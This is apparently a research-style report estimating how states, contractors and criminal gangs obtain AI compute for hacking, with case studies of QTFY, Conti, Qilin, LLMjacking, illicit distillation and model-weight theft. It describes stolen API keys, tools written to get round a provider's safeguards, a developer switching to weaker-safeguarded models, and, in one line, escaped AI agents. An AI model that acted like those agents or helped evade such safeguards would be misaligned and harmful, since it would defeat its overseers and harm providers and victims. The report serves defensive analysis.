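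The 2026 war may have changed both Iran's supply of computers and its hackers' choice of models. Strikes can destroy a data center, and power cuts can idle it. An internet shutdown can cut hackers off from foreign services, which would make a downloaded model on a local server more valuable. A few dozen chips would also be easier to hide and move than a large site. These are reasons to expect a change, but it is not publicly clear how much AI compute Iran lost or whether its hackers have moved to Chinese models since the war began.

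### Whether few chips make a weak attacker

North Korea, Russia and Iran are all compute minorities. Even if we allow generously for smuggling, each almost certainly has less than 1% of the world's AI compute, and North Korea may have almost none. In this respect, the compute-majority argument fits them much better than it fits China.

Having a minority of the world's compute has not made these states weak attackers. US intelligence agencies called North Korea's cyber program "sophisticated and agile" in March 2026, according to NK Insider's *North Korea’s new cybercriminals*. Seven months later, the country's hackers apparently carried out the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Russian and Iranian hackers were also dangerous long before language models existed. These states' main resources are trained people, time and the ability to protect their hackers from arrest.

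Having few chips does limit these states in some ways. A state that cannot train a leading model has to wait for someone else to release one, and the best downloadable models still trail the best American ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, these states would keep the copies they had but gradually fall behind. They also could not match a surge by a great power. In a long contest to find unknown flaws in the same software with equally good models, a side with 165 chips would lose to one with 144,000.

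North Korea has not needed to compete on compute. Barak used it as the example of a hostile state that stronger ones keep in check, and it still does not threaten humanity's survival. But Binance's losses depended on whether one engineer trusted a fake employer, and the American majority in compute did not protect him.

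## Contractors and tolerated criminals as deniable attackers

Most of the hackers described so far seem to work for a government, but governments also rely on proxies. These are contractors or criminal groups that attack for a state, or with its tolerance, and are separate enough from it that it can deny involvement. China buys hacking services from private companies. Russia lets ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand money to release them, work from its territory. Both look like small private attackers in a count of compute.

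A government may direct a hacking group by ordering or paying for particular attacks. It may only protect the group's members from arrest in return for bribes or information. Or it may be indifferent and not bother to stop crimes against foreigners. Proving direction requires something like an order, a contract or a payment. Evidence of protection includes officials intervening on the hackers' behalf, or a pattern of arrests that spares certain people. If the evidence shows only that hackers live undisturbed, it supports only indifference.

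### QTFY and its customers

On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. A group known as QTFY had built the platforms for its employer, the private Chinese company Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, the department's affidavit names China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army as the main users.

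QScan searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and tried to break into it automatically. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military cyber force CNMF, reports that QScan held more than 200 ready-made attacks and processed over two million tasks on a single day in 2024. QTFY also kept the results of nearly a decade of scanning, so when someone discovered a new flaw, the group could look up who had the affected equipment. Another tool, QTRouter, hid the origin of attacks by routing them through rented servers, commercial services and hijacked devices such as home routers.

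The advisory lists 23 examples of the group's activity between May 2018 and June 2026. In eight, the group scanned its targets, then tried and failed to break in. These include the two most recent examples, one in March 2026 against the US Senate and a hospital system and one in June against an election system. The Justice Department nevertheless counts the Senate among the "victims", along with NASA. The Bureau, a news site that read the affidavit, reports that NASA had already fixed the flaw the group tried to use in August 2019, so at least those attempts failed too.

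Other attacks succeeded. In May 2024, days after a flaw in a security product became public, the group took data from more than 300 organizations in the United States and elsewhere. That September, it used previously unknown flaws to breach three Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

The evidence for state direction is fairly good. The affidavit cites the Ministry of State Security's payments to the company as a sign that it hacked for Beijing. Some of the hackers had served in the army and used their contacts there to win contracts. According to the advisory, Chinese government personnel used QTRouter themselves, so the company also supplied tools to the state's own hackers.

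But the company also sold other operators access to its system, and its hackers traded attack tools and access to victims' networks with freelancers. A payment identifies a customer but doesn't show who chose each target. One failed attack was on a children's hospital, which an intelligence service would have no obvious reason to target. The system scanned almost everything, so it may have reached the hospital without anyone choosing it.

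The earlier case of i-Soon, another Chinese hacking company, shows how such a market works. In February 2024, someone published hundreds of the company's internal documents, including contracts and employees' complaints about pay. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It accused the hackers of working at the direction of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors also alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into networks on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to dozens of government bureaus. They said the company charged the bureaus about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

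The two companies shared at least one customer. The advisory records that a State Security unit in Guangxi, which did business with QTFY's employer, signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. The ministry can therefore lose one supplier and keep buying from others.

### Conti and the Russian services

Conti was one of the largest ransomware gangs when its leaders declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, someone began publishing its internal chats. In a report on 60,000 of the messages and files, WIRED found ties between the gang and the Russian state but stressed "just how tenuous they may be" (quoted in Dissent, 2022, *Leaked ransomware documents show Conti helping Putin from the shadows*).

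The Intercept (2022) concluded from the chats that Conti was an independent criminal business without formal ties to the government, though Russian intelligence apparently approached members at least once. The approach concerned the investigative journalism group Bellingcat and its files on the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Bellingcat's Christo Grozev said the group had been warned that criminals acting on an order from the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, had hacked one of its contributors. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, read an April 2021 chat as a sign that the FSB had also provided some of Conti's funding. Both the warning and the chat suggest that the FSB had links to criminal hackers, but the chat is only one criminal's statement to another about a third party.

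Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) collects further hints that the Russian state directed Conti. One senior Conti member gave Russian military intelligence a list to review, which some researchers think was a list of past targets. He also knew that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. Conti broke into the American military contractor Academi in July 2020, and the Russian government seems to have received files from the breach, although nobody knows whether it had asked for them. The report's summary describes "direct, tasking-level coordination" between gang leaders and intelligence intermediaries, but its detailed discussion of Conti calls the evidence of tasking "anecdotal", which is the fairer description.

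Evidence beyond the chats strengthens the case that Russia protects such criminals. In 2024 and 2025, European police put several members of Conti and a related gang, Trickbot, on wanted lists. Recorded Future found some short detentions and searches, but no Russian action against four men added to the lists in 2025, including the alleged leader of both gangs.

Russia treated a group of money launderers differently. American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two related services in September 2024. About a week later, Russian investigators announced that they had arrested nearly 100 people and seized rubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could have prepared such a large operation in a week, so it infers that Russian authorities had been watching the launderers for some time. It thinks Russia gave them up because they supplied money rather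 than intelligence.

Rivalry between Russian agencies could explain some of the difference. The Investigative Committee, not the FSB, made the Cryptex arrests, and some Conti members thought the police were much less friendly to them than the intelligence services were. Still, the case shows Russia can act quickly against cybercriminals when it chooses to. But its courts have been lenient, giving suspended sentences to members of REvil, another ransomware gang.

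The gangs limit whom they attack, apparently because they think the Russian government's tolerance depends on it. They have long banned attacks on Russia and other former Soviet states. Recorded Future found that, after May 2024, operators also blocked attacks on members of BRICS, a group of countries that includes China, India and Brazil. These bans show that the gangs fear angering the Russian government, but not that it chooses their victims.

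### Qilin, the busiest gang of 2026

Qilin lends its ransomware to partners, called affiliates, who break into victims' networks and keep at least 80% of any ransom. Krebs (2026), in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?*, reports that Qilin claimed at least 365 victims in the three months before November 2026, more than any other ransomware affiliate program. Krebs connected Qilin's administrator to a 36-year-old man in St. Petersburg through reused nicknames, messages from a criminal forum and breached Russian records. The man did not respond to attempts to reach him, and the identification remains an allegation.

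Qilin also claimed a victim that would interest an intelligence service. Uren (2026) reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the group briefly published 6.3 gigabytes of data it said came from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The files included the names and phone numbers of people under investigation. The bureau did not confirm that the data was genuine, but its director had acknowledged a breach of a system that supports lawful wiretaps, apparently the one involved.

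Uren finds the attack an odd choice for criminals, since the US government was unlikely to pay and might retaliate. A Russian spy might have valued the files more than any extortionist could, but that possible motive is not evidence that the state ordered the attack. A gang with many independent affiliates will sometimes attack a victim that makes no business sense. Qilin's base in Russia and long survival are compatible with state protection, but the public evidence supports only state indifference.

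### Little evidence of AI

The American advisory on QTFY mentions AI in only one sentence, which says that the group's hackers have spent two years "heavily researching and integrating AI into their processes" but doesn't name a model or a task. A scanner has little need for AI agents, and QScan ran as ordinary software on rented servers. If an agent had taken one step on each of QScan's two million daily tasks, reading 50,000 tokens each time, as in the estimate for North Korea, it would have needed about 230 H100s running all day. AI would probably help more with the few promising results, where somebody has to work out how to get further into a network.

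The evidence on Qilin is also thin. Takeda (2026), in *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026*, concludes that the gang uses AI to work more efficiently. Across all gangs, Takeda counted 90 affected Japanese organizations from January to July 2026, up from 86 in the same months of 2025. Qilin caused seven of these incidents. One country is a small sample, but the increase is far smaller than the doubling of attacks that TeamT5 reported among Chinese state-affiliated groups.

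Other gangs use AI for tasks other than the break-in. In 2025, the security company EclecticIQ reported that a new Russian-speaking ransomware operation, GLOBAL GROUP, was offering affiliates an AI chatbot for negotiating with victims. Some criminals also use ARTEX, but AI use is hard to attribute to a gang because each affiliate chooses its own tools, and the gang's administrators may not know which models its affiliates run.

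### When a private attack counts as a state's

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, finished the articles that are the main text on the law of state responsibility. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as a state's if the group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. This test is narrower than asking whether a government is "behind" a group, and it applies to each operation separately.

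International courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for its acts. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organized groups, under which general support and coordination can be enough. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, so a victim state that accuses another of using proxies usually has to meet the stricter one.

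China is responsible for the intrusions into the Energy Department's laboratories if the Ministry of State Security ordered them. If the ministry only bought the right to use a company's scanner, that does not make China responsible for the company's other attacks. Nor does a state become responsible for a past theft merely by buying the stolen data, as i-Soon's customers allegedly did. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, and a state that buys data in secret has not acknowledged the theft. Where government personnel ran an attack themselves through QTRouter, they were not proxies, and a state is always responsible for its own officials.

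Proof that the FSB ordered Conti's attack on Bellingcat's contributor would make Russia responsible for that attack, but not for the gang's ordinary extortion. A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and also breaks one of its international obligations. International law does not clearly forbid peacetime spying, so even if China ordered all of QTFY's work, much of it might not break any obligation between states.

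The same rules apply to the United States. Uren reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration decided to recruit private hackers against cybercriminals. If the companies it recruits attack on the government's instructions, their attacks will count as attacks by the United States.

A state that only tolerates attackers may have broken a different rule. In a 1949 case about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that this duty applies in cyberspace. Britain and Israel have questioned whether there is a binding rule, partly because UN experts in 2015 described a similar standard as voluntary.

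Even if the duty is binding, a government breaches it only if it knows about the harmful activity and fails to take reasonable steps. The Cryptex arrests suggest that Russian authorities watch cybercriminals and can stop them. But the state would be responsible only for failing to act, which is a lesser wrong than carrying out the attacks. An indifferent state can also say that it did not know, so the law is weakest when a state simply leaves criminals alone, which is also the easiest arrangement to deny.

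### What a count of the proxy's chips leaves out

Suppose a contractor rents 60 H100s, the low estimate for Vapor Panda's campaign, and uses all of them for attack. That is 0.0003% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the United States puts 1% of its compute into defense, then

R = (0.01 × 0.72) / 0.000003 = 2,400

If the Chinese government secretly lent the contractor 1% of the country's chips, about 20,000 H100-equivalents, *R* would fall to 7.2, but outsiders would still see a small company in Nanjing. A proxy's *s* should therefore include any compute its sponsor would provide, which outsiders can't measure.

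No published evidence shows that a government has lent AI chips to a contractor or gang. Governments may rarely need to, since a company can rent enough chips for a large campaign. A state's information would probably help a contractor or gang more than its chips. QTFY's employer had business relations with a branch of the government center that tests software for flaws. As of 2021, that center was passing flaws to the Ministry of State Security before publishing them. The advisory does not say that the ministry passed any of them on to QTFY. If it did, the contractor would gain a way into networks that scanning could not find.

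Protection gives an attacker time. OpenAI could stop its escaped agents within days of learning what they had done, while QTFY attacked American networks for about eight years. Suppose a target has a 1% chance each month of leaving open a flaw that the group can use, and the months are independent. Over the 97 months from May 2018 to June 2026, the chance of at least one opening is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁹⁷ ≈ 0.62

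An attacker that defenders shut down after a month has a 1% chance against the same target. The compute ratio is the same in both cases because it is measured at a single moment.

When a state protects criminals, it also removes its own police from the defense. Barak's argument relies partly on policing, but the police best placed to arrest a gang in St. Petersburg are Russian. If they refuse to act, foreign police have to wait for the gang's members to travel abroad. A government can have this effect through indifference alone, without supplying chips or ordering attacks.

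### Proxies as a liability

States that use proxies for secret operations risk exposure that their own agencies might avoid, because underpaid employees and angry partners leak. The i-Soon documents exposed a whole market of contractors, and the Conti chats exposed contacts with three Russian intelligence services. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the FBI seized the ransomware forum RAMP in January 2026, and that the forum's private messages then helped connect Qilin's administrator to older accounts. It also cites the security company Check Point, which said that a breach of a ransomware group's systems revealed that the group's administrator had used the name Hastalamuerte. Recorded Future found that someone using that name had publicly accused Qilin in July 2025 of failing to pay for attacks on 14 victims.

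Contractors can be careless too. The FBI searched Google accounts linked to QTFY under warrant and found years of complaints from organizations under attack, including an Ohio medical center. QTFY had also written fixed domain names into its software, so the US government could disable both platforms by seizing three domains. QTFY had paid $85.70 to register one of them and $43.83 to register another. Because those payments crossed the US border, prosecutors could use money-laundering law without having to prove that China was responsible under international law.

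Police sometimes arrest proxies who leave their protector's territory. In May 2026, Japanese police detained a 28-year-old Russian who was on vacation in Osaka. German investigators suspect that he was a developer for Qilin, according to *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (The Insider, 2026). That article says he arrived in Germany on October 2, but *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany* (Greig, 2026) cites a report that Japan sent him in June.

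These setbacks hurt individual proxies much more than they reduce the number of attacks. Qilin was the most active ransomware program in the autumn, months after the arrest in Osaka. When Conti closed in 2022, its members moved to other gangs. Recorded Future counted at least 21 new ransomware programs that openly sought affiliates after May 2024. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike warns of uptick in Silk Typhoon attacks this summer* reports that intrusions linked to China rose 150% in the year to June 2025. Most of that year came before the March indictments could have had any effect, so the rise is not evidence that the indictments failed. But the accused hackers remained out of reach in China.

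Attackers also replace the infrastructure they lose. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes an earlier network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices. The FBI disabled it even though its operators tried to stop the operation. Uren points out that it had run for more than four years. After the FBI disrupted a different Chinese network in late 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size. QTFY lost its domains, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it lost its staff, customers or records of which networks are vulnerable.

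## Attackers who steal compute, model access and model weights

A contractor or gang that can use someone else's AI account doesn't need to own chips or borrow them from a government. Businesses usually connect to an AI service with an API key, a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who gets the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

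### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that broke its rules. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-2139, and in December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a business with three kinds of members. The group had collected credentials that customers of an AI service had exposed in public sources. Creators wrote software that got around the service's safeguards. Providers adapted it and sold access, often in several tiers of service and price, with instructions for producing forbidden content. Users then made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. According to Akin Gump's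 *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the images came from DALL-E, an OpenAI model.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. The filings became public in January 2025. In channels that Microsoft was monitoring, members then speculated about who the ten defendants were and discussed how one of them, known as Fiz, had left a real name on public coding sites. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. One message described a service with more than 3,500 users and a scheme that might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of Azure use, but its writer may have had a grudge.

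In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

The lawsuit succeeded as an investigation, because the group lost a website and Microsoft obtained names. The evidence is weaker for the "powerful deterrent impact" that Microsoft also claims. The messages show that members were frightened, but not that they stopped. A civil court can't imprison anyone, and a judgment has little effect on a defendant who stays in Iran.

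### The trade in 2026

Storm-2139's customers mostly wanted images. By 2026, Anthropic was finding criminal groups whose only aim was to steal access to AI. They often sell this access through brokers to resellers, who use up one stolen key and move on to the next. Other hackers buy the keys and use them to run attacks.

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig calculated that LLMjacking could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes actual cases in which victims received bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) gives the highest of Google's figures: more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total before the thieves lost access. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

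Buyers of resold model access can become victims too. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' own Claude credentials and sold them to other resellers.

Some thieves use stolen AI keys to attack other organizations. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it, took AI keys from several victims. They used one for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist copied about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.

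### How much compute the thieves use

No public figure exists for the total amount of stolen compute, but the $100,000 day gives a starting point. Suppose that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, and that the victim's whole bill pays for chips. The thieves were then using

$100,000 / $60 ≈ 1,700 H100-equivalents

That day, they had ten times the compute of the 165-chip cluster that could run 300 agents for North Korea. The real number is probably lower, because a model's price also covers the provider's profit, staff and training costs. Newer chips would raise the estimate, since they deliver more computing power per dollar than an H100.

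The number of victims is mostly guesswork. At $100,000 a day, a victim loses $1 million in ten days. If 365 customers a year each lost $1 million at that rate, thieves would be using about ten accounts at any given time. Most victims surely lose far less, so the 365 represent a larger number of smaller thefts.

| Accounts in use at once | Losses per year | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
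|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.5 million | 1,700 | 0.008% |
| 10 | $365 million | 17,000 | 0.08% |
| 100 | $3.65 billion | 170,000 | 0.8% |

The middle row is the most plausible. Losses of $3.65 billion a year would be hard for providers and their customers to overlook. The 20 million figure is the world's stock at the end of 2025. That stock has grown since, so the thieves' current share would be smaller.

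If thieves used all 17,000 H100-equivalents for attack and the United States used 1% of its compute for defense, *R* would be about 8.5, close to the 7.2 calculated for China and the United States when each uses 1%. But much of the stolen compute goes to images, conversation and ordinary programming. If a tenth of the stolen compute went to attack, *R* would be about 85.

### Better models at someone else's expense

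A stolen key can be more useful to an attacker than an equivalent amount of compute, because it gives access to the best closed models. In the July 2026 test on a simulated company network, the strongest of these did far better than Kimi K3. The practical advantage is smaller, because a thief would usually still face the safeguards that the testers had switched off. The thief can also use only the models available to the key's owner.

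The theft also hides the attacker. A provider that notices suspicious requests sees a paying customer's name, and in the activist's case the requests were mixed with the real owner's. The kind of logs that helped Anthropic trace GTG-1002 would first lead investigators to an innocent company. That company pays for an attack on somebody else and may lose access to the model while the provider investigates.

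In the compute ratio, the stolen chips still belong to the defending coalition, so its members can take them back by canceling the key. They could not do this with chips in a Chinese data center. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to Mythos Preview, a model closed to the general public. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they could reach the model for about two weeks, nearly all of it before Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

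A bill for $100,000 in one day should shorten that delay. But an intrusion like Vapor Panda's may add only hundreds of dollars to a large company's bill, which the company might not notice. Canceling one key also does little to stop the resellers, who have others.

### Copying a model through false accounts

An attacker with a stolen key can use a model for a while. A rival developer can get something more lasting by asking the model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make small models from their own large ones. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly and without permission, typically through false accounts.

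Since February 2026, Anthropic has identified campaigns of this kind by seven Chinese developers. It published the number of exchanges (a request and Claude's response) for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
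| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, and used more than 3,500 false accounts at its peak. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The other two developers worked through resellers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

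Training on the answers takes little compute. Suppose that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contains 2,000 useful tokens, about 300 billion in total. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token, training on them once requires

6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10²² operations

The 165-chip cluster could do this in about 13 days, while training the model from scratch would take it 21 months. The developer has to start with a trained model, but it can use its own or download one. It also needs skilled staff, and will probably fail many times before it succeeds.

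It is less certain how much the copies gain. Anthropic says distillation brought large improvements in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It has also tested a defense that summarizes parts of Claude's output before users see them. To test it, Anthropic trained models on the resulting output. According to rud.is, the defense clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking but had mixed results for biology, and Anthropic considers it "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass it.

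Anthropic is the only source for the counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The counts also don't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from Claude rather than from its developer's own research. But Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that the developers valued what they got from Claude. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's precautions therefore don't protect the coalition's lead if a competitor's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

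Three of the developers also fed their own customers' conversations to Claude. Xiaomi replayed saved sessions to produce training data, while Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. One of these customers was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defense ministry, and their requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database. DeepSeek therefore let an American company see its customers' work, which those customers had no reason to expect.

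This means that hackers who use Chinese models to avoid being seen by American companies may not always succeed. The hackers whose files Hunt.io found used DeepSeek through Claude Code in June, the month before Anthropic's count began. No published evidence shows that DeepSeek passed on their requests. But attackers with the same setup may at times have used Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic may have had a record of what they did.

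Copying improves the attacker's models, which raises the exchange ratio *k* without changing anyone's share of compute. A stolen key can be revoked, but copying can't be undone, because banning an account does not remove what another model has already learned. If the developer that did the copying then publishes its model, North Korea and criminal gangs can download the improvement. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a copy.

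### Stealing the model itself

A thief who wanted all of a model's abilities would have to steal its weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. A state with the weights could run the model on its own chips, and the developer would have no account to close and no logs to read.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, that measures how well a developer protects its model weights. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Level 3 is enough to keep out criminals without state support, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states. Brianna Rosen, a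 former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. RAND could therefore have missed some defenses, but Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in its August risk report. It wrote that its current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who chain together previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer's protections do. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, but Anthropic's own admission shows that a capable state might succeed.

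It is unclear how much better the companies could do. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic has cited RAND's view that the highest security level, level 5, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Both could be right, since a company can fall well short of what is possible even if level 5 is out of reach. The companies have started hiring from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

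A state would need few chips to run a stolen model. Suppose a leading model has 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It would fill the memory of about 63 H100s, which cost about $2.5 million with their servers. One percent of China's compute at the end of 2025, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, could hold more than 300 copies, each serving many agents. Even North Korea might obtain 63 chips, though it would have more trouble finding engineers who could run such a model well.

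The thief could also get a better model than most defenders have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. If a state stole a model like that, only the developer's staff would have an equal one to defend with, unless the developer quickly gave others access.

The advantage from a stolen model would not last, because American developers release stronger models every few months. A state would have to keep stealing to keep up. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights, although a careful thief would leave little evidence. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried to get access to a Claude model before its release. The group obtained other companies' keys, but all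 of its attempts to reach the model failed.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive, partly because its own stricter customer checks and measures against copying make it harder to misuse a model through the company's service. Anthropic also runs its models in a growing number of data centers, and some of the companies that operate them have weaker security than others. Each new data center increases the coalition's share of compute, but one that runs a leading model also gives a state another place to steal it from.

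## What criminal revenue could buy: scam compounds and ransomware

An attacker with enough money can rent compute instead of stealing it. The criminals with the most money are probably the operators of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked, cheat strangers out of their savings online. The highest common estimate of the compounds' revenue is $75 billion a year. At current prices, that would be enough to rent more than a tenth of the AI compute that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

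### The Prince Group

In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. They also filed a claim on 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls this the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Prince Group owned more than 100 businesses in over 30 countries, including a bank and real estate companies. Chen denies the charges.

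The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) alleges that the group built and ran at least ten forced-labor compounds in Cambodia, with dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire. Its main business was "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends a stranger online, wins the person's trust over weeks or months, and recommends an investment that shows false profits until the victim tries to withdraw the money. One of Chen's ledgers lists Vietnamese, Russian, Taiwanese, Chinese and Western victims under different parts of a single compound. Other documents describe two "phone farms" in which 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts.

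The group allegedly laundered the proceeds through shell companies, online gambling and bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialized computers that verify transactions. Stolen money paid for the machines and electricity, and the new coins had no visible link to a victim. Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". One of the mining companies, Lubian, was once the sixth largest in the world, and another had a subsidiary in Texas. Mining chips cannot run language models, but if the allegations are true, a criminal group has already bought computers on an industrial scale and run them openly as a business.

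The forfeiture case has moved slowly. Cambodia extradited Chen to China in January 2026, and in March his lawyers asked the American court to dismiss the claim on the coins. Prosecutors argue that Chen has no standing to contest the forfeiture. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that someone took the coins from Lubian in December 2020 and the US government has never disclosed how it got them. A Chinese state agency has suggested that the United States was behind the theft. In June, prosecutors asked the judge to make Chen and the company answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026).

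Dozens of other parties want the coins too. Some hold court judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism and argue that Lubian mined the coins in Iran. In March, a New York court allowed hundreds of people injured in the September 11 attacks to pursue such a claim (Setty, 2026, *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin*). Prosecutors have rejected many claims from fraud victims, partly because the victims could not trace their own money to these coins.

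Parts of the prosecution's evidence look weak. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that a photograph presented as an example of the group's violence came from an unrelated post on a Mongolian website. It also noted that some of the frauds prosecutors describe in most detail took place in 2021 and 2022, after the coins had left Chen's control, which makes it harder to connect the coins to the victims of those frauds. The allegations about the compounds, which also rest on ledgers and messages, are less affected.

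### What $15 billion says about yearly income

The $15 billion is the October 2025 value of coins that Chen had allegedly gathered by about 2020, not a year's income. The coins were worth $3.5 billion when they disappeared in December 2020, which comes to about $600 million a year if spread over six years. Even this is a poor measure of income, because it includes any rise in the price of coins the group already held and leaves out everything the group spent or kept in other forms.

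The indictment's only figure for the group's total income is an associate's boast in 2022 that the group had earned more than $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and related crimes. (Newsday attributed the boast to Chen, but the indictment attributes it to an unnamed co-conspirator.) That would be about $11 billion a year, nearly as much as a low estimate for Cambodia's whole scam industry several years later, so the associate was probably exaggerating. Prosecutors also say that a network in Brooklyn laundered $18 million for the group from more than 250 victims over about sixteen months, but this is only one channel in one country. The group's true income lies between $14 million and $11 billion a year, and the public evidence does not narrow the range much further.

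### Why estimates of criminal revenue differ so much

Estimates for whole criminal industries vary nearly as widely, partly because they measure different things. Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025 by adding up the money victims sent to cryptocurrency addresses it had identified as belonging to gangs. The total usually rises as investigators find more addresses. It excludes victims' repair costs and lost business, which don't give the gangs any money to spend on chips.

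People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from all kinds of internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud alone were more than $5.8 billion in 2024. Many victims never report their losses, and most victims outside the United States have no reason to tell the FBI. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024, up 66% from 2023.

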